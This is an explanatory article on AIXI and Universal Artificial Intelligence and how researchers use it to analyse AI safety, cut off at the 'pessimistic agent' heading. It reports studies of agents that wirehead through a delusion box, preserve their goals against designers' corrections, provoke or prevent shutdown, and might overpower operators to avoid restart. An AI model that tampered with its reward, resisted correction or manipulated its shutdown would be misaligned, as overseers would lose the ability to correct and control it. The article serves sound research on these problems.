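# AIXI and Universal Artificial Intelligence as a Framework for AI Safety Analysis

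## The AIXI model and what it leaves uncomputable, 2000 to 2005

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns any environment a computer could simulate and acts to collect as much reward there as it can. Marcus Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). The name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi), which represents the agent's beliefs about the world in Hutter's formulas. The theory built around the agent is called Universal Artificial Intelligence (UAI), also the title of Hutter's 2005 book. No computer can run AIXI, but safety researchers use it because its definition is complete. They can restate a claim such as "a capable enough reward maximizer would take over its own reward signal" as a statement about a formula, which can then be proved or refuted.

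### The loop and the universal prior

In each cycle of interaction, the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of chess, where the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The environment is everything outside the agent, and the theory treats it as a program that takes actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. The best policy is the one with the largest total reward over a lifetime of m cycles.

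If the agent knew the environment's program, finding that policy would require an enormous but well-defined search. The conceptual difficulty is that the agent doesn't know the program. To address this, Hutter used a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then 58. Both rules fit the data, and people favour 10 because "add two each time" is the shorter rule. Solomonoff induction makes this preference exact. It keeps every program whose output agrees with the data so far and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. This weight is the chance of typing that program by tossing a coin ℓ times. The universal prior assigns a string x the total weight of all programs whose output begins with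 x, which is the probability that a universal computer fed with random bits prints something beginning with x.

The universal prior is strictly a semimeasure, meaning its probabilities may add up to less than 1. Some programs print a string x and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more. Their weight counts towards x but not towards any continuation of x, so a little probability is lost at every step. For prediction, this is mostly a technicality.

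### The equation

Write e for a percept, the observation and reward of one cycle taken together. AIXI's choice of action in cycle k then fits on one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{p:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal computer, p is a candidate program for the environment, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs p that output exactly the percepts e₁ to e_m when given the actions a₁ to a_m. The cycles before k have already happened, so any program that would have output different percepts in those cycles contributes nothing. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs in this way.

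The expression in square brackets is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. Each Σ to its left averages over what the environment might return in one cycle, and each max picks the best action given everything seen up to that point. The sums and maxes alternate because actions and percepts alternate. A chess program's search has the same structure, except that it considers an opponent's replies where AIXI averages over chance outcomes. The "arg max" at the front means that AIXI outputs the action that attains the maximum.

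Suppose only two programs are left, one of 3 bits and one of 5, and a single cycle remains. Their raw weights are 1/8 and 1/32, and dividing each by the sum gives 0.8 and 0.2. (The division changes no decision, which is why the equation leaves it out.)

| | 3-bit program, weight 0.8 | 5-bit program, weight 0.2 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Action B | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

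AIXI takes A. If an observation then rules out the 3-bit program, all the weight moves to the other program. In any later cycle, B is worth 1 and A is worth 0.

With two cycles left, the alternation starts to matter. An agent that committed to A for both cycles would expect a total reward of 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.8. But the first reward reveals which program is the true one, so AIXI plans to try A, then repeat it if the reward is 0.5 or switch to B if it is 0. This plan has an expected reward of 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5) + 0.2 × (0 + 1) = 1.0. The extra 0.2 comes from using the first reward to choose the second action. AIXI explores only when it expects to gain more reward from what it might learn than it gives up by exploring.

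### What Hutter claimed for it

The strongest early result concerns prediction. Let μ be the true environment and K(μ) the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Hutter's first paper proves that the squared differences between AIXI's predictions and the true probabilities, summed over all cycles, have an expected total of at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + \text{constant}.$$

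For an environment of 1,000 bits, the bound on the total squared error is about 347 plus the constant, however long the agent runs. Because the total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge to the truth. The theorem assumes only that μ is computable.

In December of the same year, Hutter (2000) pointed out in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* that the theorem covers only the history that actually occurs. AIXI comes to predict correctly what follows from the actions it takes. To plan well, it would also need to predict what would follow from actions it has never tried, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can. Hutter's April paper shows how bad this can get, using two environments. In the first, starting with action 0 leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 in every cycle from then on, and starting with action 1 leads to "hell", a reward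 of 0 forever. The second environment swaps the two. Whatever an uninformed agent does first, it will get no reward in one of these environments, where an informed agent would have collected the full reward. No learning algorithm can avoid this, so any claim that AIXI is optimal has to be weaker than the claim that it does as well as an agent that knew the true environment.

In his 2000 paper, Hutter presented the central claim as a conjecture. He wrote that "we expect" AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no other program learns significantly faster, counted in cycles of interaction. The same paper ranks policies by their expected reward under the universal prior after each possible history. AIXI comes first in that ranking because it is defined to maximize the same quantity.

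*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), an overview that refers to the coming book for its proofs, adds that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. AIXI maximizes a weighted average over environments in which every weight is positive, so a policy that gained somewhere and lost nowhere would have a higher average than the maximum, which is impossible. The book also contains a theorem about long-run performance. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) summarizes it as showing that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can do so, such as in Markov decision problems where no mistake is permanent. Hutter's 2012 survey is more careful and credits the result to a variant of AIXI. Work from 2015 onwards considerably weakened these optimality claims.

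"The most intelligent agent" got its best-known form only after the book. Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and turn it into a score for any policy π:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here E is the set of computable environments whose total reward is at most 1, and V is the total reward that π can expect in μ. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess, where its V is high, is only one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. AIXI has the highest possible score, again by design, since Legg and Hutter derived the measure from a ranking that Hutter had built in his book to match AIXI's equation. Whether the score deserves the name "intelligence" is an open question.

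Legg and Hutter illustrate their definition of intelligence with a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" A player who says yes wins the note, so by the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes every time. On the thirteenth, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. Legg and Hutter still consider "yes" the intelligent answer, because by their definition intelligence means acting on the evidence and a preference for simple explanations, even when doing so turns out to be fatal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for weighting those environments.

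The weights also depend on which universal machine runs the programs. Switching machines changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which makes no difference in the limit of infinite data but can matter a lot before then. If the two programs in the table had been 5 and 3 bits long instead of 3 and 5, B would have won from the start, by 0.8 to 0.1. Legg and Hutter concede that the choice of machine can change how agents rank, but they expect the change to be minor for highly intelligent agents.

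### Why no computer can run AIXI

The innermost sum of the equation ranges over infinitely many programs, some of which never print the next percept. No general method can distinguish these from programs that are slow to print it. A computer can therefore keep raising its estimate of a total weight as more programs produce output, but it cannot determine how far the estimate remains below the true value.

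*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also proves by contradiction that AIXI is uncomputable. If a program could compute AIXI's choices, a computable environment could run that program and pay 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and 1 in every cycle after the first deviation. Because this environment is computable, it has some positive weight w in AIXI's prior. In this environment, AIXI receives only zeros and learns to predict them, so the value it expects from continuing falls towards 0 and eventually drops below w. The history never contradicts the environment, so its weight remains at least w. Deviating is therefore worth at least w, since the environment would then pay full reward. An optimal agent would deviate, but AIXI cannot deviate from its own choices, so no such program exists.

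Hutter's answer in 2000 was a time-bounded version, AIXItl. Simply cutting off slow programs in the prior works for prediction, but Hutter found that it fails for an acting agent, so AIXItl searches through policies instead. It runs every policy program of at most l bits for up to t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and a rating, which is its estimate of future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest rating. To keep bad programs from being chosen because of inflated ratings, AIXItl admits only programs with a proof, up to a fixed length, that their ratings are never too high. It finds these proofs before the first cycle by checking every string of that length. AIXItl rates at least as high as any policy within the same limits that has such a proof, and it approaches AIXI as the limits grow.

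AIXItl is computable in principle but impractical to run. Each cycle takes on the order of 2^l · t steps. For programs of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, the factor 2^l is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The search for proofs also takes exponential time, but it runs only once.

Leike and Hutter showed that a computer cannot in general converge on AIXI's action, even if it keeps improving its answer for as long as it runs, although Hutter's 2012 survey describes AIXI as "limit-computable" in this sense. One reason is that actions can tie. If the second program in the table had 4 bits, A and B would both be worth exactly 1/3. A computer that refines its estimates will eventually detect a difference between two values if there is one, but no finite amount of refining shows that two values are equal, so its answer may never settle. The other reason applies when AIXI has an infinite horizon. The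 book's definition for that case counts only the rewards in histories that never end, so the agent would choose a tiny reward followed by zeros forever over a reward of 1 after which the environment stops.

Both problems can be fixed by counting every reward the agent receives and accepting any action whose value is within some small ε of the best. Leike and Hutter proved that this near-optimal agent is computable in the limit. The loss is slight, since ε may shrink over time, but the agent cannot tell when the computation has run long enough.

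In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues published MC-AIXI-CTW, a working approximation of AIXI. It replaces the space of all programs with a data-compression model that predicts each bit from the bits just before it, and it replaces the exhaustive look-ahead with random sampling of possible futures. According to Hutter, the same agent learned TicTacToe, Kuhn Poker and Pacman by trial and error without being told the rules. This answered the complaint that UAI was only theory, but the agent is now of historical interest. The safety results concern AIXI itself and its idealized variants.

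### Where the reward and the agent sit

Those results depend mainly on two features of the set-up. The first is that the reward is an input. It reaches the agent through the same channel as the observations, and the environment produces both. Hutter explained in 2003 that humans will ultimately be the environment, and they want to dictate to the agent what is good. But AIXI maximizes the reward it receives, and nothing in the equation refers to humans or to what they meant to encourage. A program in which the reward rises because someone is pleased differs from one in which it rises because the agent has tampered with the reward channel only in length and in how much reward it produces. In 2012, Hutter listed questions about an imagined robot with an AIXI brain, including whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher for more reward and whether it would take "drugs", his word for hacking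 the reward system. His guess on drugs was "likely no", because an early death would make the long-term reward small.

In the AIXI model, the agent also sits outside the world it acts on. Hutter's formalism treats agent and environment as two machines joined by two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts, and each machine has a private work tape that the other cannot reach. The environment can keep sending unfavourable percepts, but it cannot alter the agent's computation. The possible worlds AIXI considers are all computable, so none of them contains AIXI itself, which is uncomputable. A robot's computer, by contrast, is part of the world the robot acts on, and later critics made this difference their main objection to the whole approach.

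## Theorems on wireheading, self-modification and death, 2011 to 2018

In 2012, Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, whose reward depends partly on its battery level and condition and partly on a teacher, and asked what would happen if someone released it into society. He guessed that it would probably improve itself, copy itself if it thought the copies useful for its goals, and kill itself if its upbringing had taught it to expect maximal reward forever after death. He left open whether a pure reward maximizer would be friendly or murderous.

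Hutter argued that because AIXI is completely defined, questions about its behavior can have definite answers instead of guesses. His group at the Australian National University (ANU) looked for those answers over the following years. A typical paper adds a real-world feature that the original model leaves out, such as a sensor the agent can tamper with, and derives what the agent would do. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* places work on AIXI-like agents under "exploratory engineering", the study of machines that nobody can build yet.

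Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, list the group's problems as corrupted rewards or data, self-modification, decision theory and corrigibility (an agent's willingness to let people correct it). They sort the sources of misalignment by where the failure occurs, classifying corrupted reward as a failure to give the agent the right goal and harmful self-modification as a failure to make it keep that goal.

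### The delusion box

Hutter guessed that AIXI would probably not take drugs, but alongside that guess he cited a paper that suggested it would. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau put a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. In each cycle, the agent outputs an ordinary action and a program for the box. The box runs that program on what the world sends back, and the agent receives only the result. The box represents any way an agent might control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

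Ring and Orseau compared four agents that learn and plan as AIXI does but have different utility functions, or rules for scoring a history. The reinforcement-learning agent, of which AIXI is an example, uses its reward as its score, so it programs the box to report a reward of 1 in every cycle. The goal-seeking agent scores when its observations show that it has reached a goal, so it has the box produce those observations. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each correct prediction, so it has the box produce predictable observations.

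Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. It scores well by ruling out possible environments, which requires observations that many of them fail to predict. The agent programs the box's output, so that output cannot help it distinguish between worlds that all contain a delusion box and differ only in what lies behind it. To learn which of these worlds it is in, the agent needs observations that the box has not altered.

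An agent that isn't sure the box works can still find it worth trying. Suppose ten steps remain and honest work pays 0.6 a step, or 6 in total. Trying the box costs one unpaid step. If the box works, each of the other nine steps pays 1. If it doesn't, the agent goes back to work and earns 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. An agent that gives the box a probability p of working therefore expects

$$9p + 5.4(1-p) = 5.4 + 3.6p,$$

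which exceeds 6 once p is above 1/6. With 100 steps left, the threshold drops to about 1.5%, since one lost step can now improve 99 others. Ring and Orseau's own threshold is 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the average honest reward. For r̄ = 0.6 that is about 0.71, much higher than 1/6 because their comparison is deliberately unfavourable to the box. If there turns out to be no box, they credit the agent that reached for it with nothing and the honest agent with full reward.

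Both calculations assume that the agent has already explored enough to consider the box's existence as likely as the argument requires. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. The conclusion about reward still follows almost directly from the definition. According to the short entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

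Hutter doubted this because he expected a drugged agent to die early. Ring and Orseau's second model, where the environment can read and overwrite the agent's code and so kill it, weakens that argument. A reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward while leaving the rest of its observations intact, so it can keep watching for danger. In a simplified case, where the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that makes the box output 0, they argue that the optimal reward maximizer behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are worse off because they have to replace what they see to use the box.

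This matters for safety because a wireheaded agent might be harmless or might fight to stay switched on. In a later talk, transcribed in the forum thread *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, Hutter conjectured that such an agent would go on protecting itself and acquiring resources, and he invited students to prove or disprove this. A participant in the thread conjectured instead that an agent able to rewrite its reward function completely might become a feedback loop that needs almost no resources.

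Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. But its utility function gives people no way to assign it a task and does not discourage experiments that harm them.

### Reward as evidence

In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed avoiding wireheading by scoring the state of the world instead of the agent's inputs. A chess agent of this kind values a winning position on the board and gives no value to a sensor's false report of a win. The approach requires an accurate model of the world, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that agents with bad models have simpler problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot himself while drying his hair. The greater difficulty is writing the utility function, which is hard for a goal like making people happy and harder if the agent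 represents the world in a form its designers can't read.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep the convenience of reward while removing the agent's incentive to fake it. In their model, a person with a true utility function u* observes the world state s and sends the reward u*(s), but the agent may receive a different reward if it has tampered with its sensor. The agent doesn't know u*, so it treats the reward it receives as evidence about u* and tries to maximize u* rather than the reward.

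Treating reward as evidence of what a person wants does not by itself prevent wireheading. In Everitt and Hutter's example, the agent thinks it two-thirds likely that a lost game is worth −1 to the person and one-third likely that it is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 in either case. The agent can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report +1. A reward of +1 after a loss is possible only under the second hypothesis, so the agent becomes certain that the person wanted it to lose and values the loss at +1. By tampering with the evidence, it has made an easier goal look like the right one. Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further constraint, an agent of this kind values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximizer does.

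Their constraint compares two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s, given everything it knows, including the condition of its sensors. C(r | s) is the probability of r according to its beliefs about the utility function alone. The agent may take an action only if

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward r and every state s to which the action could lead. Losing with a rigged sensor fails this test, because B gives a reward of +1 a probability of 1, while C gives it only 1/3. Losing with an honest sensor passes, but it is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, less than the 0 of a neutral position, so the agent avoids losing.

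Under this constraint, the agent values an action by the utility of the states it might lead to, averaged over what the agent believes about u* before it sees any reward:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \Big[ \sum_{u} u(s)\, C(u) \Big].$$

The observed reward is no longer part of what the agent maximizes, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk is informative, but deciding to look shouldn't change the estimate of whether there is any. In this analogy, wireheading would be holding up a picture of milk while looking.

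The constraint's main advantage is that designers don't have to list the ways of tampering with a sensor. Instead, they need beliefs B and C that agree whenever the sensors are intact. The result assumes this, and also that at least one action passes the test. The second assumption is demanding because the equality must hold in every state the agent considers possible. An agent with a universal prior would give some probability to its sensor breaking whatever it did, so the test might rule out every action. Everitt and Hutter ask whether it would be enough for the two predictions to agree on average.

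To show that the agent also learns the true utility function, the paper further assumes that sensors stay intact unless the agent deliberately tampers with them. The theorem covers only a single action followed by a single reward. The paper leaves longer interactions, where an agent could prepare its tampering over many steps, to later work.

Their experiment is equally small, with 20 states that combine five conditions of the world with four of the sensor (honest, inverted, stuck at −3 or stuck at +3). The agent can choose any state directly. The reward maximizer always chose a state with the sensor stuck at +3. The constrained agent first had to work out C from B, using two states known to be honest and ten candidate utility functions. Under most settings, the only actions that passed the test led to states with an honest sensor. This confirms that the algebra works as intended, but only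 in a world where the list of possible utility functions is short and contains the right one.

### Agents that can change their own goals

Tampering with a sensor leaves an agent's goal unchanged, but an agent that could edit its own code might change the goal itself. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would resist such changes, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that whether an agent resists depends on how it calculates the value of its future.

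In their example, a chess agent discovers a bug in its text interface. One command would replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Suppose ten games remain, a win is worth 1, and the agent would win seven games if it kept its goal but only one if it changed it, because it would no longer care about winning. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which calculate as follows:

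| Agent | Scores the future with | Assumes future moves come from | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goal it will have then | its present policy | 7 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present goal | its present policy | 7 | 7 |
| Realistic | its present goal | whatever policy it will then have | 7 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal, and Everitt and colleagues prove that doing so is optimal for such an agent. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it doesn't realize that it would play differently after the change, and it may damage itself by accident. Designers typically build ignorant agents when they assume that actions can never affect the agent itself, as AIXI's original set-up does. The realistic agent predicts that its successor would lose games, so it keeps its goal.

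The theorem for realistic agents shows that if the agent's first policy is optimal, then every policy it later adopts, after any number of modifications, also acts optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. The proof considers one modification at a time. Adopting a policy that would do worse after some possible percept has a lower expected value, so an optimal agent doesn't adopt it. Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. The 2016 result covers every optimal policy, which safety requires because nobody can be sure which one an agent will follow.

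The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. It does not cover changes that other people make to the agent or tampering with the agent's inputs. A realistic agent whose utility is the last reward it received would not edit its utility function, but it could still hack the chess program that sends the reward.

Whether it is good for an agent to keep its goal depends on the goal. If the designers wanted to correct a mistake in the original utility function, the realistic agent would resist, because the correction makes the future worse by its current utility function. For the same reason, an agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns about human values might switch off its own learning. Everitt and Hutter designed their value learner to avoid this. It scores an action by what it will believe about u* after seeing the reward, so learning doesn't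 conflict with its goal. They left open whether the two results can be combined in one agent.

### Death as missing probability

AIXI's universal prior is a semimeasure, so the probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed interpreting the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die, since an agent that receives no percept never acts again. They proved that a reward maximizer values death exactly as it would value entering a state that gives zero reward forever, even though nobody has programmed a value for death into it.

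Because the value of death is fixed at 0, subtracting a constant from every reward can change the agent's choice. An agent that can either live for ten more steps at a reward of 0.5 per step or die now will choose to live, since living is worth 5 and dying is worth 0. If every reward is 1 lower, living is worth 10 × (−0.5) = −5 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent chooses death. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the shift would lower the value of every policy by the same amount and leave the choice unchanged, but here it lowers the value more for policies that keep the agent alive longer.

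Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative and some action has a value other than 0, an agent that already knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is from biased evidence, because it observes only the steps it survives. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight and predict the same percepts, but one gives a 10% chance of death at every step and the other gives none. After 20 steps of survival, the risky hypothesis has 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 times the weight of the safe one, so its share of their combined weight has fallen from 50% to about 11%. If the risky hypothesis is true, only the agent's death could correct this error, and the agent learns nothing from dying. Martin and colleagues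 prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying, along the path it actually takes, falls to zero whatever the true risk is. AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it. For example, if it never jumps off a cliff, its survival gives it no reason to think that jumping is safe.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that it is as natural to interpret the shortfall as total ignorance about what comes next as it is to interpret it as death. Under that interpretation, an agent that assumed the worst about whatever it couldn't predict would have no reason to find the shortfall attractive, even with negative rewards. *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the same paper, suggests that this may support pessimism under ignorance, but warns that a utility function both safe and useful will not be easy to write down.

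### Shutdown as an incentive

Martin and colleagues suggested that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire. A weak agent would do its work because it didn't know how to end its existence, while a much more capable one would find a way to do so before it became dangerous. In his later talk, Hutter presented this as an alternative to explicit tripwires, which a clever agent could evade. *The AIXI perspective on AI safety* lists it among the schemes that need only some provable general properties of the agent's predictions, but concedes that critics can easily find flaws in these schemes.

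The builders would choose the range, but anyone with later access to the reward system, including the agent, could undo that choice by adding 1 to every reward. If the range runs from −1 to 0 and the agent controls its reward channel, it can give itself a reward of 0 forever, which makes living worth as much as dying. A ceiling of −0.1 would restore the preference for death, which is worth 0, since ten steps at the maximum reward would total −1. This holds only while the hardware enforces the ceiling, because an agent able to write +1 into its own reward register would prefer to live and wirehead.

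The scheme's timing is also doubtful, because it needs dying to be difficult, and a robot that can walk may find a cliff long before it threatens anybody. The builders would have to make death impossible for a weak agent but possible for a strong one, which means deciding in advance how strong is too strong. An agent whose first attempts to die failed might also wrongly conclude that they were never dangerous, since surviving a risk makes AIXI more confident that there was no risk.

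*MLAB Talk on the Shutdown Problem* sets a stricter standard, under which an agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should neither prevent nor cause the button press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. An agent with negative rewards has a reason to get the button pressed, for instance by misbehaving until its operators shut it down.

In the theorem, death is certain and final, but people can restart a machine. If the agent expects its operators to switch it back on for ten more steps at a reward of −0.5 each, shutting down only postpones a loss of 5. To avoid that loss, it must make sure nobody can restart it. A forum comment titled *Has anyone reviewed Marcus Hutter’s ASI Safety via suicide?* objects that a sufficiently intelligent agent might overpower the people who want to keep it running. The commenter, who had not watched the whole talk, also doubts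 that anyone could build a competitive system around explicit reward ranges, and points out that a safe agent that switches itself off does not stop a rival from building a dangerous one. Martin and colleagues had acknowledged that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem.

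## Unsafe exploration, cautious agents and the 2024 textbook, 2015 to 2024

An agent has to learn about its world before it can act well in it. It may never find out that its beliefs are wrong if it explores too little, but exploring too much may lead it to destroy itself.

### A prior that forbids experiments

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied how a bad choice of the universal machine behind AIXI's prior affects its behavior. For any computable policy π, such as "always press the left button", they constructed a prior that gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. They call this a dogmatic prior because it makes AIXI follow π, whatever π is, to avoid this "hell".

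The construction mixes an ordinary universal prior ξ with its hellish version ν:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

For ε = 0.1, the shares are about 0.91 for ν and 0.09 for ξ. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, leaving π is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so at most 0.09 overall. AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. While it follows π, experience can't change the shares, because ν and ξ predict exactly the same percepts. AIXI could test the threat only by leaving π, which it avoids because it expects leaving to be disastrous.

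In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and π gets every third bit right. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI also scores 1/3, which is worse than guessing by coin toss. The machine that defines such a prior can be close to an ordinary one. For ε = 0.01, it needs only 7 extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary machine. A difference of that size causes at most a few extra errors in Solomonoff prediction, but it can determine everything AIXI does. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture ξ itself, by pairing each environment with a copy that permanently gives zero reward once the agent departs from π.

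This weakened most of what Hutter had claimed for AIXI between 2000 and 2005. AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter intelligence score only if the score and the agent use the same universal Turing machine. With some choices of machine, AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum, and with others an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Pareto optimality turned out to be trivial. If two policies ever disagree, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that makes the first policy's choice at that point and 0 forever to any other. The second policy does worse there, so it can't match the first in every environment. The same argument applies to any two policies, so every policy is Pareto optimal. The book's theorem about long-run performance doesn't cover the class of all computable environments, and Laurent Orseau had already shown in 2010 that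 AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal in that class. It may never learn to act as well as an agent that knew the true environment from the start.

The theorem about AIXI's predictions still holds, but Leike and Hutter concluded that every remaining optimality result for AIXI was either trivial or dependent on the choice of machine, and they called AIXI a "relative theory" of intelligence. They consider the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. A definition could require a short translation to and from some reference machine, but choosing the reference machine raises the same problem.

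### Curiosity and traps

The obvious remedy is more exploration. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent (2013) explores whenever its expected information gain exceeds a slowly falling threshold. Averaged over time, its performance approaches that of the best policy in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter warned that, to achieve this, BayesExp takes actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

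Five years later, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that the danger comes with the goal. *The AIXI perspective on AI safety* singles out the first of these authors, Michael Cohen, as an exception among researchers who mostly use AIXI as a negative example, since he has spent most of his career on safety in the AIXI setting. The theorem concerns agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal. For such an agent, with probability 1,

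$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

in every computable environment ν. Here h is the history so far, V^π is the value of the agent's own policy from that point on, and V* is the value of the best policy from the same point. This is a modest standard. An agent at the bottom of a pit meets it if no policy could get out.

The theorem adds one assumption about the true environment, called "No Heaven", which says that the agent's value never approaches the maximum, so it can't find a course of action that leads to near-perfect rewards forever. Under these conditions, every event with probability 1 either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed computable plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. If the event is the agent's destruction, the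 agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot with no means of destroying itself has lost most of its ordinary abilities. They note that even a pen gives a person that means.

The proof begins with a plan that the agent has tried, say, 50 times without benefit. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far and pays the maximum reward forever after the 51st try. The agent has to approach optimal behavior in that environment too, so it can't stop at 50, and the same reasoning applies to any other number. It therefore tries every computable plan again and again. If one of those plans carries a 1% risk of destruction each time, the chance of surviving 500 tries is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and it keeps falling as the agent continues.

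For agents like BayesExp, which approach optimality only on average, the conclusion is slightly weaker because it requires the dangerous opportunity to recur in a lasting fraction of all time steps, not just infinitely often. The three asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss explore so thoroughly that they reach the same outcome even without the No Heaven assumption.

One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, a question that an asymptotically optimal agent would have to settle. He didn't think it likely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing out on something enormous.

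Most reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues object that an algorithm designed on this assumption may fail catastrophically where it is false.

The theorem also makes AIXI's reluctance to explore look more reasonable. In an example from the same paper, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either always gives 0 or starts to give 1 from some unknown step onwards, and the agent considers these two possibilities equally likely. At the start, the chance that action 1 already gives 1 is 1/4. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying it once is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.59, more than the 0.5 from never trying. But if the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will ever give 1 drops to 1/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46,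 so the agent never tries action 1 again. This may be a mistake, but the same caution keeps an agent from trying fatal actions, such as jumping off a building. Whether AIXI stops exploring at a sensible point depends on its prior, as the dogmatic case shows.

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor, who could be a human, choose its action. It does this more often the more it expects to learn. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. In the long run, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

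Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where about a fifth of the cells held traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It asked for help on about 7% of steps. But Mentee is safe only while it is exploring. When it acts on its own beliefs, it may generalize badly and walk into a trap that the mentor never showed it.

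### The pessimistic agent

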